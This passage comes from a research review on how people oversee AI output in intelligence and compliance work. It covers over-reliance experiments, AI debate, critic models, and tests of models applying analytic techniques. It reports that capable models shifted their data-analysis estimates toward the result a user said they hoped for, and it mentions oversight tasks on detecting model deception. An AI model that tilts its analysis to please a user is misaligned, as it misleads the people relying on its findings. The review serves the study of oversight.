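Agencies are giving AI a larger part in analysis while these questions remain open. According to QOSHE's *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis* (2026), a reposted commentary from April, the CIA plans to build AI assistants into the software its analysts use. They would help draft judgments, test conclusions and sort data, and would flag trends for people to review. The agency had already produced at least one report with AI assistance. Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work* adds that the CIA expects to use AI "coworkers" and teams of AI agents.

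Speed is a large part of AI's appeal to intelligence agencies. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the CIA cannot wait for an approach without risk. At the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, some work now takes days or weeks, and the cybersecurity chief expects AI to do it "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

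*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, calls for systems designed around people, so that people do not have to adapt their work to the technology. Dstl offers it to anyone interested as its current thinking, not as a binding rule.

The general US standards for intelligence reports also cover some of the problems with AI output. The 2007 version, for example, requires analysts to describe the quality and reliability of their sources. An analyst who followed this requirement closely would have to find out whether several AI summaries came from one document. Artner and colleagues found that few of the reports they read consistently described source reliability, whether or not the reports used a structured technique.

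Pfaff's June 2026 article in the CIA's journal proposes more specific measures. She fears that AI will produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses and push analysts towards the most common interpretation. She also expects junior analysts to learn less if drafting with AI replaces discussions with their mentors. She argues that AI can affect an analysis early by shaping how analysts frame the question and which options they consider.

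Pfaff recommends that analysts label what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used. She says agencies should train analysts to recognise AI's faults and should use several models alongside human judgment. She also recommends that agencies reinforce structured techniques and other ways of expressing dissent, and keep audit logs to help investigate mistakes. She reports no trial of these measures, so the case for each depends on reasoning and on evidence from elsewhere.

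Disclosing the finance manager's prompts would help the compliance officer detect whether he had selected his evidence, although the prompts alone might not show how many reports he had discarded. Using several models is less promising than it sounds, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Structured techniques may also work poorly when there are too many plausible hypotheses. Heuer thought that more than seven were hard to manage in a matrix, and a model can generate fifty in a minute. The officer would need a way to decide which ones to put in the matrix before she started rating evidence. Base rates could help, since a convincing hypothesis can still describe something that almost never happens.

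Other writers want agencies to change faster. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns that US intelligence could become obsolete unless it transforms its methods. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes a system in which people and AI collect, analyse and distribute information at the same time. Today a reviewer can stop a weak judgment before it reaches a reader, but that would be harder in such a system unless its designers included a step where work waits for approval.

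The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* answers the practitioners' concerns more directly. It points out that finished reports usually leave out the hypotheses an analyst rejected and her doubts about sources. With AI tools, analysts could record every step and give readers a searchable log.

Such a log would save a lot of writing, but it might be weaker evidence of careful thought. An analyst who writes down herself why she rejected a hypothesis has probably considered it, but a model can generate a page of rejected hypotheses for a conclusion that nobody questioned. A log would be more useful if it recorded things a reviewer could check, such as which documents the model opened, what instructions it received and when a person changed the draft.

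Pfaff would use audit logs and reviews after the event to find out when AI led analysts to a wrong assessment. This requires someone to notice that the assessment was wrong. Agencies that examine only their known failures could learn how those mistakes happened, but not how often AI-assisted judgments are wrong or whether they are wrong more often than judgments made without AI. To learn that, they would need to record probabilities and outcomes for both kinds of judgment, as the Canadian unit did for its forecasts.

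## Experiments with people judging AI answers and arguments

Experimenters choose questions with known answers, so they can tell immediately which judgments were wrong. They show people an AI system's answer to each question and count how often people accept wrong answers. They also have to count how often people reject right answers, because someone could avoid over-relying on AI by rejecting everything.

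The two counts combine into overall accuracy:

accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × share of right answers people accept) + (share that are wrong × share of wrong answers people reject)

Many experimenters make the AI wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of cases so that there are enough errors to study. Overall accuracy would differ with a more reliable system, so the rates at which people accept correct and incorrect answers are more useful to an overseer.

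### Explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that people could follow but usually not solve. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups of 25 people differed only in what they saw with the answer. A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before it answers.

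| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The table only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4, while traces raised acceptance only of right answers. Two-sided arguments cut acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7 points. But each group made only about 200 judgments, half of them on wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

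The best display also depends on how reliable the AI is. With these acceptance rates, two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgments than one-sided arguments only if the AI is right less than about 64 per cent of the time. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, people who saw one-sided arguments would judge 71 per cent of answers correctly, and people who saw both sides would judge 66 per cent correctly. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the arguments would be right 90 per cent of the time. An overseer may still prefer the two-sided display, because approving a fraud can cost far more than querying an honest payment.

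Participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer correctly. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, but only 56 per cent of their judgments were correct, compared with 67 per cent when they found the trace unhelpful.

Experiments with easier questions show a larger effect on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an explanation without sources were right 78 per cent of the time when the model was right and only 17 per cent when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer explanations raised people's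 confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People's confidence was better justified when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence.

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. If a report lists the fourteen invoice numbers, the compliance officer can look them up in minutes. She would have nothing to look up in a page about the company's sound financial controls, although it may read just as well.

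*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested two aids for checking AI answers about a document. People judged the answers with the document alone, with passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or with an explanation from a language model. Both aids made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI more when they had an explanation and less when they had passages, and those with explanations were worse at detecting its errors. An aid that speeds up checking can therefore change which mistakes people make, even if it doesn't reduce overall accuracy.

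### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who are given an explanation can still accept the AI's answer first and think afterwards. Another approach requires people to commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's, or to wait or ask for it. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions.

An AI's answer influences people even when they check it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 per cent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot. The chatbot's answer still anchored their judgment because they saw it first. Some participants checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

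Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that forcing functions can reduce over-reliance on AI, and *AI Watchdog* describes them as more reliable than explanations for one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Showing only part of the AI's solution, so that people have to finish it themselves, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

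People who answer first may also stick to their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made a judgment and then received AI advice. In 21 per cent of all cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. People adopted the correct advice in only 34 per cent of those cases, so in about 14 per cent of all cases they stayed wrong after seeing the right answer.

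The same paper tests another way to use a person's first answer. A person and an AI system judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people advice, mainly because the second person had no earlier answer to defend and tended to side with the AI when it was right. The extra work depends on how often the first person and the AI disagree.

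Independent human judgments are worth having even when people are no more accurate than the AI. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 oversight tasks, such as spotting deception by a model or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right on 62.5 per cent of the tasks, and the model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent. But the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all tasks, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78 per cent. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two different models' errors were with each other (0.60).

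Choosing between the two sources was difficult. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, and even with the best rule for each, the combined result was on average 0.3 points worse than the better source alone. An overseer can therefore use an independent answer to find disagreements to investigate, but may not be able to tell from a confidence score who is right.

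The compliance officer cannot read four hundred pages before she looks at the system's conclusion, but she could judge a dozen payments from the original records and write down her answers before seeing how the AI classified them. She would learn something about its error rate, and the reports would not have influenced her judgments.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed that AI systems should stop recommending answers. In his design, evaluative AI, the person chooses a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may also suggest new hypotheses or filter out unlikely ones. Like ACH, evaluative AI makes people compare several hypotheses with the evidence, but it lacks ACH's rule of ignoring supporting evidence.

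*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested the idea in two experiments. The system measured each item by its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so weights are added where ratios would be multiplied. An item with a ratio of 9 in favour of a hypothesis has a weight of 0.95, and one with a ratio of 3 against it has a weight of −0.48. The sum is about 0.48, which corresponds to a ratio of 3 in favour (9 ÷ 3). Support and opposition therefore count equally, as Bayes' rule requires.

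People who used this display made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. They also rejected slightly more correct AI output. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) notes that their decisions took no longer. These results are better than those of any ACH trial, but the comparison groups also had AI help, so the experiments do not show whether people did better than they would have alone. Participants also paid more attention to the evidence than to their own background knowledge, which is an advantage only if the system has chosen the evidence fairly.

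In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Participants could search the web. This study did include a group with no AI help. Nine other groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output: its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Each group had about 72 people. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60 per cent of the time.

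People without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Those who saw search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 per cent of the time, and this was the only display that significantly improved accuracy. It improved accuracy when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right (79.3 against 71.3 per cent) and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong (64.0 against 61.5 per cent). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right about 85 per cent of the time on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on the others, so overall accuracy was about the same in the two groups.

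The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with raters from the same pool, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An organisation that tests a display on new staff could therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping them.

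Jain and colleagues got the best results by dividing the work between the AI and people. They accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62 per cent, and otherwise used the majority vote of people who were given quotations. This was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. But they chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences, so it might work less well on new ones. Shi and colleagues set their cut-offs on separate tasks and found no such gain on average.

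Removing the recommendation does not always prevent over-reliance. In one of the two kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tested, people saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument for it, without being shown which one the model preferred. Groups with this help were right on 20.6 per cent of the tasks that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7 per cent without help. On a test of spotting lies by AI models, when the list included the right answer but the model preferred a wrong one, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 per cent of the time.

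The other kind of help more closely resembles a structured technique. The model Gemini divided each task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. On the tasks Gemini got wrong, group accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

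Overall accuracy hardly changed with either kind of help (61.7 and 64.5 per cent, against 62.5 without), because people did better on the tasks that the models got right but worse on others. This trade-off is bad for safety, because people recognised 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2 per cent with the list of answers and 84.9 per cent with the divided task. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change.

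Jain's participants received quotations and had to reach a verdict themselves, while Shi's received a list of finished answers with persuasive reasons. Shi's list contained no arguments against any answer, unlike Miller's design and the two-sided display that Palod and colleagues tested. This suggests that the compliance officer should ask for the delivery notes and bank entries that bear on each explanation of the payments, and compare them before reading the AI's conclusions.

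### Debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each system has a stake in one answer, unlike a single AI that presents both sides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that defending a false claim would be harder than exposing it.

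Early experiments with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. In such experiments the adviser, called a consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time.

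Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In each session, a person gave an initial answer, questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The study included 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

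In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten less familiar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The study had 507 human participants across five experimental conditions. Each participant judged one pair of opposing statements, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

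| Percentage of correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultant | After consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate improved judges' accuracy in both experiments, but working with a consultant did not. Rahman's mainstream judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate, in 8.6 per cent of debates compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a consultant.

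The second experiment provides weaker evidence than its 16-point gain suggests. The judges who saw a debate initially scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so guessing afterwards would have raised their score by almost nine points. The percentages correspond to about 92 people with a debate and 80 with a consultant, and with groups of that size, the final nine-point difference between them could be due to chance.

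The comparison with a consultant also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues report the results separately for consultants who defended true and false answers. Combining their figures, judges ended up right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37 per cent when it defended a falsehood. If q is the share of cases in which the consultant is right, then

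accuracy with a consultant = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

When q is about 0.70, this equals the 70 per cent that debate achieved. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right more often, they would do better with the consultant than with a debate. They might trust such a consultant even more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Debate is therefore most valuable when the overseer has reason to doubt that the system is usually right.

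Neither experiment had a group who spent the same time reading the sources without AI, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the question. Jain and colleagues did compare people who saw a debate with people who had no help. The debate consisted of two complete fact-checks, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and one that it was not. People who saw the debate were no more accurate than those without help. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they also did not benefit when its verdict was right. The debaters had only one turn, and nobody had trained them to argue both sides. The display also contained twice as much text as any other, so people may have ignored it.

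Debate is also slow. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, so the compliance officer could judge about 43 claims in an eight-hour day. She would have to reserve debates for the few claims her decision depends on, such as whether the deliveries took place. She would also want the debaters to cite records she can open.

Carro and colleagues found that combining people's verdicts statistically helped more than discussion. When they grouped people's separate verdicts and weighted them by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after them. Letting people discuss a debate after they had judged it made no difference. Of all the judges who had read a debate, 61 per cent were right, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. About a quarter of these confident judges were still wrong, so a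 confident verdict should not end the inquiry into a large payment.

In a simpler form of opposition, one AI, the critic, looks for faults in another's work and a person decides whether they are real. Jain and colleagues cite McAleese and colleagues (2024) on CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in AI-written code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that finds more real faults also tends to invent more. If most of the faults on a list are imaginary, the officer wastes time on them and may stop checking before she reaches the real one.

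### Several AI answers that agree or conflict

A few experiments have given people several AI opinions that disagree for reasons those people do not know, as the officer's twelve reports do, unlike debaters, who disagree because someone told them to.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) varied the number of AI advisers. Each of 260 people in Japan made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. People answered, read advice from one, three or five advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Before reading any advice, people were right 64 per cent of the time.

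People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the subjects. Accuracy on income was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68 per cent with three and 64 per cent with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject. One reason may be that five advisers can split three to two, and advice did not improve people's accuracy when they did.

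People were much more likely to adopt the majority's answer when it was unanimous. In the income task, people who had first disagreed with the majority of three advisers switched to its answer 84 per cent of the time when all three agreed and 44 per cent when one dissented. This often helped, because unanimous advice was usually right. But when people had started with the right answer and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 21 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60 per cent if it was divided. A single dissenter gave people some protection from the majority's errors but also led them to ignore more good advice.

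In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which was correct, and others named Germany. When there was only one passage, or all of them agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different answer adopted the AI's. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 adopted the majority's answer.

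Conflict between two passages improved people's scores on questions about the text, but conflict among three did not, after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first. Some participants in the three-passage group counted how many passages gave each answer. One was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages", although those two passages were paraphrases of the same text. The officer could make the same mistake with her nine favourable reports.

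Other experiments found mixed results on whether people respond to conflicting AI outputs at all. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), people were less willing to accept a model's answers when its responses were inconsistent. One group, who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines, agreed with 87 per cent of answers when the responses were consistent and 57 per cent when they were not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw separate AI assessments of the same item, each based on a different type of data. They followed the AI more when the assessments agreed, but disagreement did not change their decisions, even though it could help show where the AI was wrong. The paper suggests that one possible reason is that the display did not explain what a disagreement meant. An overseer may need an instruction for these cases, such as "find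 the document that one report used and the other did not".

It is sensible to follow AI systems when they agree if they seldom make the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with two AI agents. When the agents agreed, teams switched to their answer more readily, were highly accurate, and rejected fewer correct answers. People in these experiments usually had no way to check whether agreement came from separate sources or one source repeated.

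### The missing experiment on volume

None of these experiments gave anyone more than five AI opinions on a question, and no known trial has used dozens or hundreds of reports. The compliance officer's main difficulty, a file too large to read, therefore remains untested.

A useful trial would have to separate the number of reports from the amount of information in them. Researchers could create accounts for several fictional companies and plant fraud in half of them. For each company, an AI system would produce 3, 12 or 48 reports, some with wrong conclusions. In one version, all the reports would reword the same three readings of the records. The correct probability of fraud would be the same at every volume, so any extra confidence among people with 48 reports would be a mistake caused by volume. In another version, each report would cover different records, and a careful reader should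 do better with 48 than with 3.

Every participant would have the same time, perhaps an hour per company, and would finish by giving a probability of fraud and deciding whether to accept the AI's conclusion, reject it or investigate. The researchers would compare these groups:

- People who use whatever method they like.
- People who fill in a full ACH matrix.
- People who first sort the reports by the records behind them, then judge each set once.
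- People who see evidence for and against each explanation, with no AI conclusions.
- People who see only the original records.

The last group is necessary because people might do worse with the reports than without any. The researchers would also record which reports people opened.

Such a trial needs many judgments. Suppose people accept 50 per cent of wrong conclusions without a technique and 40 per cent with one. Researchers would need about 390 independent judgments of wrong conclusions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. One person can supply several judgments, but they are partly dependent, because a person who trusts one conclusion tends to trust the others. If each person judges ten wrong conclusions and the correlation between those judgments is 0.1, the ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 5.3, independent judgments. Each group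 would then need about 74 people. At an hour per company, each group would spend 740 hours reading, not counting the companies about which the AI is right.

A first trial could be much cheaper. Two groups would read about the same company, one with three reports and the other with 48 rewordings of those three. The researchers would compare only the two groups' confidence. If the second group were more confident, the first remedy to test would be sorting reports by source.

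## Tests of AI models that apply the techniques or judge evidence

The compliance officer could give her four hundred pages to another AI model, which could group the reports by source, list possible explanations for the payments and fill in a matrix within minutes. She would then have to decide how much to trust the result. Researchers have tested several parts of this job, mostly on shorter files than hers.

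### Models that choose their own techniques

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested whether structured techniques help models generate hypotheses. They built 988 cases from expert documents, such as scientific papers, accident reports and engineers' accounts of computer failures. An AI system removed the conclusions and kept the facts. In an accident case, for example, a model reads the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history, but not the investigators' conclusion about the cause. It then proposes explanations and gives evidence for each.

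Fifteen models answered the cases first directly and then with 12 optional skills adapted from Heuer and Pherson's handbook, including brainstorming, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy and ACH. They could choose which skills to use and run several in sequence. The ACH skill counts only the evidence against each hypothesis, so it has the same scoring fault as Heuer's version.

Another model, seed-2.0-pro, compared the answers two at a time. The criteria were how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, how insightful they were and how well the evidence supported them. Where a case allowed several hypotheses, the criteria also included their range, distinctness and usefulness. Each pair was compared twice, once in each order. A statistical model then turned the wins, losses and ties into ratings centred on about 1500, much like chess ratings.

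The last two columns below show the average change for the three scientific subjects (biomedicine, machine learning and social science) and for the three analytical ones (company finances, computer failures and accidents).

| Model | Rating without skills | Change with skills | Change, scientific cases | Change, analytical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
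| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | −58 | −101 | −15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | +6 | −11 | +24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1578 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1578 | +9 | −12 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 1511 | 0 | −18 | +18 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1502 | +3 | −31 | +36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1488 | −39 | −69 | −10 |
| GLM-5 | 1474 | +7 | −7 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1435 | +27 | +10 | +42 |
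| MiniMax M2.5 | 1433 | −5 | −40 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1405 | +6 | −12 | +24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1358 | −28 | −35 | −21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | +88 | +33 | +144 |

With the skills, nine models improved and six got worse (Qwen by less than half a point), and the average change was almost zero. Kimi K2.5 won 12 per cent of its comparisons without the skills and 21 per cent with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 72 to 57 per cent. Zhong and colleagues call the effect conditional because it depends on which model uses the skills. How well a model did without the skills hardly predicted whether it would gain from them (a rank correlation of −0.10), so an overseer would have to test the model she plans to use.

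The skills lowered the average rating by about 25 points in the scientific cases but raised it by about 25 in the analytical cases, where 11 of the 15 models improved. The analytical cases are closer to the officer's problem. They also allowed several hypotheses, while the scientific cases asked for one, so techniques that produce many ideas may have had more opportunity to help.

Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' working and found one likely cause of the losses, which they call candidate compression. A model would develop several plausible explanations while using the skills, then leave most of them out of its final answer. The officer could guard against this by asking the model for all the explanations it developed, as well as the ones it rates highest.

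The benchmark's results cover the whole set of skills, so ACH's contribution cannot be isolated. The benchmark also did not test models using the same amount of work without named techniques, so extra work alone could explain some of the gains. In the cases that human experts checked, the background material averaged about 3,000 tokens (a little over 2,000 words), far less than the officer has to deal with.

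### What an AI judge's score means

The benchmark did not score whether a model had found the true cause of an accident or failure. That was reasonable because Zhong and colleagues wanted to test models at the stage when investigators should still be considering several possibilities. But an explanation could fit the facts, suggest useful checks and still be wrong, so a high rating shows only that a model produces promising hypotheses.

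Human experts made 1,500 comparisons in three subjects, and their overall ranking of the models closely matched the AI judge's (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order). Agreement was much lower in biomedicine, at 0.53. A second AI judge produced a similar ranking, although the two judges gave the same verdict on only 66 per cent of individual comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of cases removes much of that noise, but the officer, with only one case, would face all of it.

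Zhong and colleagues compared the two AI judges only on answers written without the skills, so the measured effect of the skills depends on one judge, seed-2.0-pro.

The results also depended on the form of the question. When the same judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, the average scores ranged only from 4.0 to 4.85. Hypotheses drawn from the experts' original documents ranked first out of 31 entries on this scale but eighth in the pairwise comparisons. If the officer asks a model to rate her twelve reports out of five, it may give them all similarly high scores. Asking it to compare two reports at a time would probably distinguish them better.

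### Whether conclusions survive a change of wording

A model that sorts evidence should reach the same conclusion whatever the user hopes to find. In their hospital-merger experiment, Allen and Peterson gave models a neutral prompt to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other prompts began "I want to show" and named the desired result, either that prices rose or that they did not. The models could run code on the data. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, then did so again with the same figures relabelled as shop revenue. The experiment produced 2,160 responses in all.

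Allen and Peterson built the data so that prices eventually rose by 7 to 10 per cent in three hospital departments and did not change in three others, making the average eventual rise 4.17 per cent. A sound but simpler analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would find about 2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt, but all four reported much smaller effects when the prompt asked for a finding of no increase.

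Allen and Peterson suggest that one ability may explain both results. A capable model can find several defensible ways to analyse the data and can also infer what the user wants. The models' methods changed with the prompt. They were generally most likely to use fixed effects, a standard way to remove lasting differences between hospitals, when the prompt was neutral. Few models allowed for the gradual rise in prices, and those that did were mostly strong models trying to show an increase. This adjustment is correct, but it also makes the estimate larger.

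The size of the trade-off is less certain, partly because of how Allen and Peterson measured stability:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If one model's estimate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent and another's falls from 12 to 10.5 per cent, both have fallen by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing each fall by the model's neutral estimate gives a shift of 0.75 for the first and 0.125 for the second. The second model looks steadier because its neutral estimate was far too high. This ratio also becomes unstable in departments with no true effect, where an accurate estimate is close to zero. A separate nine-point score for method and accuracy also fell most among the strongest models, though their scores started higher.

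Someone could also read "I want to show" as a request for a one-sided case, which a helpful assistant might reasonably write. Allen and Peterson answer that a model can present a case favourably without changing its estimate. Their objection is reasonable when the user, like the officer, would treat the output as analysis.

In a matrix, the effect of this kind of pressure could be hard to notice. Suppose the officer mentions in her prompt that she hopes to clear the supplier, and the model raises each of ten likelihood ratios for honest business by 25 per cent. A ratio of 2 would become 2.5, which few readers would question. Together, the ten changes would multiply the odds of honest business by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.

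Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. The officer could ask the model to determine whether fraud took place, then to show that it did, then to show that it did not. If the ratings change while the documents stay the same, the wording is affecting the result. Stable ratings would suggest that the wording has little effect, but not that the ratings are correct, since a model that misreads a bank statement may misread it the same way each time.

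### Judging work that has no answer key

The officer also needs to know which reports are well made. She can check a total, but there is no simple test for whether an investigation asked the right questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) studied a similar problem by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

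Even that score is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, and the best of 19 guessers would often score near the top of that range. Every other model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, scored within that range. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it used more computation, which suggests that its result was not all luck.

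The human judgments used as the standard were uncertain too. Researchers had 90 minutes to judge about 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal, before discussing them. At that stage they agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, counting judgments at every level of confidence. A commenter on the forum copy of *TASTE* doubts that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded.

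Two of the models' faults would matter to the officer. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers. The officer could still try reversing the order of the reports and hiding the question they were written to answer, since both take little effort.

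A model can also be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, the older model Llama 3.3 70B approved every proposal that the experts considered sound, but it caught only 5.4 per cent of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, it caught 55.6 per cent of the weak proposals but approved only 74.4 per cent of the sound ones.

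Under the standard prompt, the model approved 100 per cent of sound proposals and 94.6 per cent of weak ones, so it was only 1.06 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as a weak one. Under the stricter prompt, it approved 74.4 per cent of sound proposals and 44.4 per cent of weak ones, which raised this likelihood ratio to about 1.7. Overall accuracy could hide the improvement. If nine in ten proposals were sound, the model would be right 90.5 per cent of the time under the standard prompt and 72.5 per cent under the stricter one, even though it approves nearly every weak proposal under the standard prompt.

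### A matrix that the overseer can edit

Another approach is to have a model draft the matrix while a person makes the decisions. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a collection of documents. A model extracts each argument and labels its parts using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. The parts include the claim, the evidence for it, the assumption that makes the evidence relevant, and conditions under which the claim would fail.

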